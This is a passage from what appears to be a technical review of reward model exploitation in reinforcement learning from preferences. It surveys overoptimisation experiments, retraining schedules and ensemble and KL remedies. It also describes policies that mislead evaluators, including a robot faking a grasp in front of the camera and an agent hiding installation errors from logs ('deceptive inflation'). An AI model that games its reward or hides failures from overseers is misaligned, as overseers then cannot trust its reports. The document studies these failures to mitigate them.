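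The type of task could explain part of the pattern. A walking robot can usually improve by making small changes to its gait, and comparing recent gaits shows which changes help. An arm that has not yet reached the handle needs a different kind of behaviour, and its recent clips may all be failures. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

The two approaches are also compatible. An exploration bonus leads the policy to uncertain states, which then appear in the newest trajectories, so queries restricted to those trajectories would cover them. Hu and colleagues point out that QPA's changes could be added to exploration methods such as RUNE, but they did not test that combination.

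## Policies that exploit the reward model where nothing has been labelled

Exploration bonuses are designed to steer a policy towards behaviour that few comparisons cover. A policy can also reach such behaviour without a bonus, because it is trained to maximise predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions may be errors about behaviour the evaluator has never judged. Reward model exploitation is behaviour that raises predicted return through the reward model's errors while true return stalls or falls.

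Language-model researchers often call this "overoptimisation". *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when the reward model is fixed, predicted return almost always improves, while true return improves for a while and then often starts to fall.

### Telling exploitation apart from other failures

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a poor score in an agent trained on preferences. The reward model may not fit the comparisons, the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward, the evaluator may give wrong answers, or the evaluator may want something different from what the game rewards. Exploitation can happen even when none of these applies, because a reward model that fits every comparison may still be wrong about behaviour that no comparison covers.

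| Problem | Fit to the evaluator's answers | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Poor | Usually rises | Improves little |
| Wrong answers | Good, but the answers are wrong | Rises | Improves little or falls |
| Failure to optimise | Good | Stays low | Stays low |
| Exploitation | Good | Rises | Stalls or falls |

Wrong answers from the evaluator and exploitation of the reward model can produce the same pair of curves, but new comparisons can distinguish them. If the policy is exploiting a gap in the data, a competent evaluator who compares the new behaviour with the old will prefer the old. If the evaluator's judgment is the problem, the evaluator will favour the new behaviour again.

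Predicted return can also mislead while the reward model is still being updated. Comparisons do not fix the scale of the model's rewards, so predicted return may rise only because the latest refit produced larger numbers. Scoring the old and new policies with the same saved version of the reward model avoids this. The problem does not arise if the reward model learns from numerical rewards, as in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). In one of that paper's runs, a policy trained on a frozen reward model reached a predicted return far above any true return possible in the task, while its actual performance collapsed.

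### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose a robot has one well-labelled behaviour with a true value of 1, which the reward model scores correctly. The robot could also do 100 other things that no comparison covers, each with a true value of 0. The reward model's errors on these are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, so its scores for them are right on average.

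However, the policy picks the behaviour with the highest score rather than an average one, and the expected highest score among the 100 is about 2.5. The policy therefore gives up a behaviour worth 1 for one worth nothing. The chance that none of the 100 scores above 1 is $0.841^{100}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

The more behaviours the policy can search, the larger the error it finds. The expected highest score is about 1.5 among 10 unlabelled behaviours and 3.2 among 1,000. A better optimiser is therefore more likely to maximise the predicted reward, but also more likely to exploit its errors.

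Suppose the evaluator sees the exploit, and the next refit correctly lowers its score to 0 without changing anything else. The policy moves to the behaviour with the next-highest score, which is about 2.1 on average, and then to one with a score of about 1.9. About 16% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1, so about 16 of the 100 behaviours have to be labelled before the policy returns to the good one. The true return stays at 0 throughout those 16 rounds, and only the predicted return changes, falling a little each time.

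### When a refit changes other scores too

A neural network computes all its scores from shared weights, so correcting one score usually changes others, which can make repair much faster. If the 100 behaviours form 20 groups of five, and each group shares the same error, one correction can repair a whole group. About three groups start above 1, so about three rounds are enough.

Refits can also create new errors. Suppose each refit corrects the labelled behaviours but gives all the others new random errors, as might happen if the network restarts from new initial weights and has little data. Lowering one score then does not reduce the number of exploits among the rest. With 50 behaviours still unlabelled, the chance that none scores above 1 is about 1 in 5,600. On average, the policy tries about 86 of the 100 behaviours before it settles on the good one.

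Discarding old comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did in Atari, can mean that the exploits are never all corrected at once. If each correction in the example lasted only 10 rounds before the old score returned, at most 10 of the 16 exploits would be corrected at any time, and the policy would keep cycling through them.

Retraining can therefore remove exploits or replace them with new ones, depending on how the reward model generalises from each correction. The arithmetic does not show which outcome is more common, because real errors are not independent and refitting does not completely replace them.

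### Frozen and live reward models in Atari

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. In the Atari game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should generally give feedback while the policy is learning.

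One likely explanation is that a beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. The reward model can then learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that beating the opponent is good. Christiano and colleagues did not report the predicted return of these agents, so it is unclear whether the reward model scored long rallies too highly or just lacked the data to score winning higher.

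Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models more directly. They first ran their full method on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each, using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 answers from the evaluator. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

Training a policy against a finished, frozen reward model was not significantly better than live training in any of the nine games, although a fixed, fully trained discriminator had made learning easier in the digit-recognition task. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it was much worse. The curves for these three games show clear exploitation, with the predicted return rising sharply while the game score collapses.

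The loopholes arose partly because the reward model timed rewards imprecisely. The learned reward matched the game score less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and in some games an agent can exploit this. For example, suppose picking up a key is worth 1, and the reward model spreads that reward evenly over the ten steps ending in the pickup. Every compared clip that shows the full approach includes the pickup, so its total reward is correct. But an agent can walk nine steps towards the key, earn 0.9, back away, and repeat this forever.

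With a live reward model, the evaluator can mark exploitative behaviour as bad once it becomes common in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. They still saw exploitation during live training, especially when some answers were wrong. The game score dropped for a time while the predicted return rose, but the exploitation persisted only when the feedback was frozen.

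The query schedule may explain why such drops can last a while. The evaluator answered about 52 queries per round of 100,000 steps at the start of training, but only about five by the end. If an exploit appears in 5% of clips, the queries in an early round will almost certainly include it, while those in a late round have only about a 40% chance of doing so. The exploit can therefore spread for several rounds before anyone labels a clip that shows it.

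Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training the agent and the reward model together is "not intrinsically problematic". The results support this for these games, since live training did at least as well as frozen training in all nine. They are weaker evidence about why the frozen models failed. Each new agent received no new comparisons, but it also started from scratch with a finished reward model, which may have scored its clumsy early behaviour badly. Continuing to train the original agent after stopping the feedback would have separated these two effects.

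Choosing the best run should also have favoured the frozen reward models, if anything, though a run can do well because its policy was lucky rather than because its reward model was accurate. Most of the experiments used scripted evaluators, and the exploitation curves show only one run per game.

Updating the reward model during policy training helps only if the new feedback is correct. *Modification-Considering Value Learning* describes a test in which the observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. The reward model had to be frozen in this test because further updates would have taught it to predict the bonus too.

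### Errors that joint training hides

A reward model trained alongside a policy can contain serious errors that the policy never encounters. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent usually stayed there, so the outer room appeared in few comparisons, and the reward model sometimes scored places in the outer room highly.

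The original agent was already in the right room, so it did well despite the reward model's false high scores, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". They then froze the reward model and computed the best policy for it from scratch. Some of the new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

A second experiment used a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and kept the number of comparisons fixed while varying the amount of policy training between rounds of queries. Total training ranged up to 8 million steps. With more training, the original agents earned higher true returns, but new agents trained on the frozen reward models earned lower ones.

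The comparisons from a training run of 8 million steps mostly showed good running, while those from a run of 1 million steps covered a wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longer run overfitted to good running and could not guide a policy that had not yet learned to run. The effect may not be general, since it did not appear in their grid worlds and the running task has a very simple true reward.

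These results limit what the good record of live training in Atari shows. A high true return shows that the policy is not currently exploiting errors in the reward model, but such errors may still exist. If the policy later changes, because of a refit, a new random seed or a stronger learning algorithm, it may begin to exploit them.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated retraining removes exploitation. Their policy is a language model with 410 million parameters, whose actions are pieces of text. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for the evaluator, and its scores are treated as the true reward.

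In each round, the current policy answers 1,000 instructions twice and the evaluator picks the better answer to each. A new reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy trains against it for 6,000 steps. The reward model stays fixed within a round, so each round is a separate experiment with a frozen reward model. The researchers ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

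$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

A KL of 200 over an answer of 256 tokens (word fragments) means each token is typically about 2.2 times as likely under the new policy as under the starting one.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, when each round restarted from the original policy, the true reward stayed positive even at that KL, and the gap between predicted and true reward had shrunk. The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some exploitation remained under every setting the researchers tried, and the distributions of predicted and true rewards still diverged when the policy moved far enough.

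Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the reward model had four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. But training on only the latest 1,000, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, also prevented the collapse, so new comparisons of the current policy's behaviour helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Training was most reliable when every round restarted from the original policy. When the policy continued from the previous round, it could not recover after exploiting the reward model a second time, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. It had also become much less random, so it tried fewer alternatives. Starting from a mixture of old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

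Robotics and Atari agents normally continue from their previous policy, yet Ibarz and colleagues saw them recover. The length of the rounds may explain part of the difference. The Atari agents had 500 short rounds, so new comparisons could arrive before an exploit took over, while the language model had only four long rounds. The tasks and algorithms also differ, and no experiment has varied only the length of the rounds in both settings.

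Wolf and colleagues connect their results to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ is "performatively stable" if refitting it to data from the policy it produces gives the same parameters:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\ \ell(x, y; \phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the data produced by training the policy on reward model $\phi^*$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy training generally breaks this condition. If two behaviours score 2.50 and 2.51, a refit that raises the lower score by 0.02 can completely change what the policy does.

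A stable reward model fits the behaviour that its policy produces, but it can still be wrong about behaviour that the policy avoids.

### Continuous retraining in a larger language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the evaluator. The offline version collected all comparisons from the original policy before any further training. The periodic version collected new comparisons from the latest policy every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons), then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. The online version made small updates to both after every 64 comparisons.

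The best online method tested, which also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose queries, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. This is strong evidence that joint training can use feedback efficiently, although the methods also differ in how they choose answers for training.

Earlier online algorithms improved at first and then declined sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate helped, but gave worse final results than a small change to the policy update. For a pair of answers, the original update uses the signal $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. If $p = 0.7$, the signal is +0.2 for the first answer and −0.2 for the second. The new version adds a small positive constant to both signals, so a constant of 0.05 would change them to +0.25 and −0.15.

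This fix changes only the policy's update, so the decline may have come from the optimisation method rather than from ordinary exploitation. The two are hard to separate because making one answer less likely makes others more likely, including answers the evaluator was never trained on. Weaker negative signals might therefore also keep the policy closer to labelled behaviour, but Asghari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

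### Teaching the reward model about failure in advance

Researchers can train the reward model on a wider range of behaviour before the policy finds an exploit. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed. A model trained only on successful demonstrations tends to learn that progress increases with time, so it may keep rewarding a robot that has just dropped a cup. *Event2Reward* therefore adds recordings of failed and clumsy attempts, with labels for moments when the robot loses or regains progress.

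One test removes a stage called "rollout joint training", where "joint" means training the reward model on several kinds of recordings at once. The recordings come from other robot datasets and a simulator, not from the policy that later trains on the reward. With or without this stage, the reward model stays frozen during policy learning, so the test cannot show whether updating the reward model during policy learning is better than freezing it.

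The benefit of the extra stage was also small and uncertain. On ten simulated tasks, the success rate after 200,000 steps rose from 70.1% to 72.2% when the reward model had an average of 20 recordings per task for final tuning, and from 64.5% to 67.0% when it had four. Average success over all of training rose by 3.4 and 4.1 percentage points respectively, with 95% confidence intervals of −2.5 to 9.2 and −0.6 to 8.9. Both versions already used some failed attempts in final tuning, and the extra stage added training time as well as data.

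Another test gives better evidence that labelling failures helps. On four harder tasks, success averaged 36.7% over training when the reward model learned from labels for lost and regained progress. It averaged 19.1% when the reward model learned from the same mixture of recordings without those labels, so including recordings of failure was not enough by itself. Each version used only one trained reward model, so the variation between reward models is unknown.

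The way Nie and colleagues use the predictions also limits exploitation. They keep the task's own reward for success and add only the change in predicted progress, $p$:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$$

If $p$ is set to zero at the end of an episode, the discounted sum of the added terms is $-p_0$, whatever the robot does. A robot that repeatedly drops and picks up a cup therefore gains nothing overall. Errors in $p$ can still slow or misdirect learning, but they do not change which policy is best. This protection requires a true success signal, which preference-based learning usually lacks.

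### Penalties for disagreement

RUNE pays the agent a bonus where its reward models disagree. A pessimistic reward instead treats disagreement as a warning of possible errors and subtracts it:

$$r^{\text{pess}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \hat r_{\text{std}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an action that three models score at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 earns 0.17 instead of the mean of 0.5. Worst-case optimisation is stricter and uses the lowest score, 0.1.

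The earlier example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose three reward models make independent errors on unlabelled behaviour, each with a standard deviation of 1, and all score the well-labelled behaviour correctly at 1. The table gives the expected number of worthless behaviours, out of 100, that score above 1. It also gives the chance that an unlabelled behaviour with a true value of 2 scores below 1, so that the policy does not choose it.

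| Score the policy maximises | Worthless behaviours above 1 | Chance of passing up a behaviour worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 16 | 16% |
| Mean of three models | 4 | 4% |
| Lowest of three models | 0.4 | 40% |

Averaging the models' scores makes the policy less likely both to adopt exploits and to reject better behaviour. Taking the lowest score almost eliminates exploits, but rejects a much better behaviour 40% of the time. Wrongly rejecting a behaviour is harder to correct in online training, because the policy produces no clips of behaviour it avoids and the models may go on disagreeing about it.

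These figures hold only if the models' errors are independent. If all three models make the same mistake, they agree and the penalty is zero, so 16 exploits remain under every rule. Reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same kind of network probably share many errors.

In the two-room grid world, McKinney and colleagues replaced the single reward model with the average of five. All the new policies then did at least as well as the originals. The extreme scores in the outer room shrank because the five models rarely made the same large mistake in the same place. Averaging made little difference to the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

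Wolf and colleagues had less encouraging results. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one alone. Worst-case optimisation worked better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and at the larger size it nearly matched a single model trained on all the comparisons. Reward models from earlier rounds had not been trained on the newest behaviour, so their scores for it could be inaccurate.

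A strong penalty could also hold back an agent that still has much to discover, since it discourages the kind of exploration that helped Nabail and colleagues' robots. A possible compromise is to use uncertainty to choose queries but leave it out of the policy's reward. In their best method, Asghari and colleagues use a separate model of uncertainty to help select which answers the evaluator compares, and train the policy on the ordinary reward estimate. The evaluator can then check uncertain behaviour without the policy being rewarded for producing it.

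### Limits on how far the policy moves

Another approach is to keep the policy close to a reference policy whose behaviour the reward model has already seen. Language-model training usually does this by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ from the predicted reward. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose an exploit scores 2.5, a good behaviour scores 1, and the reference policy produces the good behaviour 1,000 times as often as the exploit. With $\beta = 1$, the exploit's higher score multiplies its relative frequency by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, so the good behaviour remains far more common. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so the exploit becomes about 3,300 times as common as the good behaviour.

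The penalty doesn't depend on whether a high score is a mistake, so it would restrict a new behaviour that really is worth 2.5 exactly as much as an exploit with that score. But a very small penalty has little effect. Wolf and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0001$, so even a KL of 200 subtracted only 0.02 from the policy's average reward.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a KL penalty with stopping training when a detector finds signs of exploitation. Early stopping gave better results on a 7-billion-parameter language model, as judged by GPT-4, possibly because the KL penalty restricts the policy throughout training, while early stopping leaves it unrestricted until a problem appears. But the advantage depends on a reliable detector, and stopping ends any further improvement.

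A simpler way to stop is to limit the length of training. Because of its glucose-monitoring result, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the researchers used while repairing the reward.

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy can also fail to prevent exploitation of the reward model in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter language model learned first from a fixed set of preferences, under restrictions of different strengths, and then online. Exploitation during the online stage rose with each increase in the strength of the earlier restriction. A more restricted policy is usually expected to exploit the reward model less, because it starts closer to the behaviour in the reward model's training data.

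The rank correlation was 1.0, but that describes the order of the results, not the size of the effect. The reward models learned from general conversations, while the online stage used school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they may have been unreliable on those problems even for a policy that had barely changed. The experiment also varied the restriction before online training began, so it does not show that a limit during online training would make exploitation worse.

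## Behaviour that misleads the evaluator

New comparisons can correct the reward for an overrated behaviour only if the evaluator can see what is wrong with it.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge.

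The whole account is a few sentences and an animation. OpenAI does not report how often the behaviour appeared, how many comparisons were used, or whether the robot learned to grasp properly after the lines were added. The accompanying paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, does not mention the case. The account is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it does not show how common the failure is.

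### From a misleading view to a bad policy

The failure starts with the evaluator, who judges only a view of the scene. Because a clip shows a three-dimensional space in two dimensions, a hand in front of an object can appear to be holding it. The contractors in the 2017 robotics and Atari experiments were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. This discourages guessing, but it gives them no reason to mark down a hand that seems to be holding something. The researchers recognised a similar limit in the robotics tasks and removed the penalties for large torques, because evaluators cannot see torque.

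The reward model then learns to predict the evaluator's judgments. It may have better information than the evaluator, since in the 2017 robotics tasks its inputs were the robot's observations and actions, not the video. But if the evaluator judges a real grasp and a fake one to be equally good, a reward model that fits those judgments well will reward both.

Training pushes the policy toward whatever behaviour earns the most predicted reward. Closing the fingers around an object takes precise control, while moving a hand in front of it so that it appears to be grasped is easy, so the policy is likely to learn the fake grasp first. If evaluators mistake this for a real grasp, the reward model can predict their labels accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce it.

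Suppose a fake grasp looks successful 90% of the time and a real attempt only 40%, because the robot still often drops the object. If only one clip looks successful, the evaluator prefers it, and otherwise picks at random. When a query compares a fake with a real attempt, only the fake looks successful in $0.9 \times 0.6 = 54\%$ of cases, and only the real attempt does in $0.1 \times 0.4 = 4\%$. The evaluator picks the fake in half of the remaining 42%, and so prefers it in $54\% + 21\% = 75\%$ of cases overall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fake's total learned reward is then $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than the real attempt's.

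More answers make this ranking more certain. The chance that most answers favour the real attempt is 10% with five answers and 0.6% with 21. The real attempt would rank higher only if it looked successful more than 90% of the time, and a policy that has switched to faking gets no practice at real attempts.

Now suppose that white lines reduce the fake's apparent success rate to 10%. The evaluator then prefers the real attempt 65% of the time, but the answers from before the lines were added are still in the data. If there are 300 of these old answers, the real attempt needs more than 500 new comparisons to win a majority overall. Deleting the old answers would be much quicker.

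### Model error and evaluator error

If $r_{\text{eval}}$ is the reward that the evaluator's judgments imply, the total error in a learned reward has two parts:

$$\hat r - r = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_{\text{eval}})}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{eval}} - r)}_{\text{evaluator error}}$$

with all three rewards on the same scale. If a fake grasp is really worth 0, the evaluator's judgments put it at 0.9 and the reward model puts it at 1.5, then the model error is 0.6 and the evaluator error is 0.9. Enough new comparisons can remove the first part, but they leave the second exactly where it was.

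Accurate new labels can correct a reward model's errors in unlabelled states, such as those exploited in frozen Atari reward models. Occasional slips by the evaluator tend to average out over many answers. But in the fake grasp the evaluator makes the same mistake consistently, so the 2017 method's allowance for random answers does not help.

Most evidence on joint training comes from experiments with scripted evaluators. These evaluators have access to the true reward, so the experiments could not have produced a fake grasp of this kind.

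The camera case may not count as co-adaptation, because a reward model fitted once to clips that included fake grasps, and then frozen, would also reward them. In that respect, the case resembles that of the walker that earned a full score on one leg because its hand-written reward was flawed from the start.

However, the number of mistakes the evaluator makes depends on the policy. Suppose the evaluator is fooled by 90% of fake grasps. If 2% of early clips show a fake grasp, it misjudges about 1.8% of clips. Once the policy fakes 90% of the time, it misjudges 81%. A check of the evaluator's accuracy early in training would have missed the problem. The evaluator's weakness does not depend on joint training, but joint training can lead the policy to exploit it and fill the data with examples of it. OpenAI did not compare the live run with a frozen reward model, so it is unknown how much joint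 training contributed here.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of evaluators with a partial view. The evaluator sees observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about which sequence of states $\vec s$ produced them. The evaluator then judges the clip by the average return over those possibilities. Ordinary preference learning ignores this step. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, it recovers (up to a constant) the return that the evaluator believes in:

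$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o(\vec s))}\left[G(\vec s\,')\right]$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, and an evaluator who sees the hand in front of the object is 90% sure that the grasp is real. A fake grasp then has a $G_{\text{obs}}$ of 0.9 but a true return $G$ of 0.

The overestimation error of a sequence is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the truly best one. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy looks better to the evaluator and has a higher average overestimation error. In overjustification, it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return, because it gives up something useful to make its good work visible.

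If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the learned policy must show at least one of two failures, more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy. The average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals the believed return minus the true return. The policy that looks best has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it, which is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

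In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. Installing a graphics driver earns a reward of 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install a second package called CUDA, which earns 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, so that a failure earns −6 but leaves no trace in the log. A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure.

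Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. The true total is 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, so the evaluator values the ambiguous log at their average, −2.

| Plan | True return | Return the evaluator believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

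Training selects the plan that hides errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. Normal logging would look better to the evaluator only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure.

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best plan is to stop after installing the driver, which has a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values that plan at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has a true return of only −2.5, but it looks better to this evaluator, who can see from the log that nothing was hidden. Giving up true return to reassure the evaluator in this way is called overjustification. A grasping robot might similarly waste time turning each object towards the camera.

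Lang and colleagues also tested a reward model that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account. In four settings based on small software examples, ordinary training led to a wrong policy every time, while the belief-aware version led to the best policy in three. The tests used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known exactly, which would not be true of a person.

The fourth setting failed because the comparisons could not determine the reward. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the evaluator's answers show only the average reward of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the cases equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the answers exactly as well as 0 for normal logging and 20 for hidden errors, which would favour hiding errors. Comparisons of other behaviour sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Otherwise, the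 evaluator needs a view in which the two outcomes look different, as the white lines provided for the robot.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also treats the camera case as one in which the evaluator falsely believes that the robot has grasped the ball. It proposes representing the evaluator's beliefs by the strengths of a set of features, instead of a probability for every possible state. Learning could then use a belief model flexible enough to include the true one, without specifying the true one exactly. This work is also theoretical.

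### When people reward the wrong steps

People can also see a clip correctly and still give answers that teach the wrong task. Ibarz and colleagues replaced their scripted evaluator with human contractors in nine Atari games. Agents trained on the contractors' answers performed similarly in most games, better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In games that require a lot of exploration, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. Such feedback can reward promising steps before the agent scores any points, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for heading towards a door can keep approaching it without ever going through.

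In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also penalized deaths, which do not lower the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit.

The fake grasp depended on a hidden part of the scene, but none of this does. The instructions may have contributed, because Ibarz and colleagues told annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each segment. A 1.7-second clip can show a step in the right direction but rarely shows whether that step achieved anything.

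Ordinary mistakes by the contractors explain some of the gap. They gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. Adding similar error rates to the scripted evaluator made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The plots comparing human-trained reward models with the game score also use only one human run per game, so some of the differences could be chance.

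Human shaping can work well. In the 2017 experiments, evaluators were told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned significantly better from their answers than from scripted ones. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score. Shaping may have worked in these cases because standing upright and catching up with other cars remain useful for the whole task, while moving towards a particular place in Montezuma's Revenge stops being useful once the agent arrives. Ibarz and colleagues found that recordings of expert play guided exploration more consistently than comparisons did.

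### Vision-language models as evaluators

Many recent robotics systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. This model often serves as both evaluator and reward model, so any mistake in its judgment becomes an error in the policy's reward.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on such a model's scores. On a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose during training but the robot never succeeded, because the model often predicted success too early. *RoboReward* (2026) reports similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to go on, and only 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

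A stricter threshold can remove some false successes. *VLAW* (2026) found the model's direct yes-or-no answers too optimistic, so it counts an attempt as successful only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes on 40 attempts that people had labelled. A stricter threshold would not help with behaviour that the model confidently misjudges.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *CriticHack*. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a frozen visual reward model. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, as measured by the simulator.

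| Reward used in training | Opened the correct drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who saw only the success rate would think that training with Robometer had gone well. The effect also transferred to a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures there rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion.

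Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, which is the usual measure of accuracy. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, and these are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the KL-penalty formula, which multiplies each outcome's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, and using only these averages, successes would rise to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. The measured rates were 27% and 25%. A mistaken outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

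Researchers can test before training whether a policy is likely to learn behaviour that misleads the evaluator. They label one batch of the initial policy's attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The test's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. In a stacking task, the test correctly identified the one arrangement of cubes in which training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, the rate of this error rose from 20% to 69%.

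These experiments used frozen reward models, so they do not show what would happen if the models were updated regularly. A person who knows which drawer the instruction means could correct the mistake with new labels, but labels from Robometer would repeat it.

### Other cameras, state information and longer clips

Another camera would not have fixed Robometer's mistake, because the wrong drawer was already in plain view. A second camera is the obvious remedy for a fake grasp, but its usefulness depends on how the views are combined. Suppose the fake looks successful 90% of the time from the front and 10% from the side. The average is 50%, still above the real attempt's 40%. Using the lower score would expose the fake but also penalise real grasps that one camera misses.

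*RMTL* (2026) uses the average score from six cameras as the reward, after finding that scores for the same moment can differ widely between cameras. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *AnyviewMeter* that averaging can make scores less accurate. On a cube-picking task, Robometer's scores from its best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with task progress, but averaging them with scores from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434. Tu and colleagues instead adapted the model to process two views together, along with the camera positions, so that it can use whichever view contains the evidence. Across four simulated tasks, this reduced the error in estimated progress by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. They have not yet trained a policy on these scores, so it is unknown whether a policy would find poses that mislead the model in both views.

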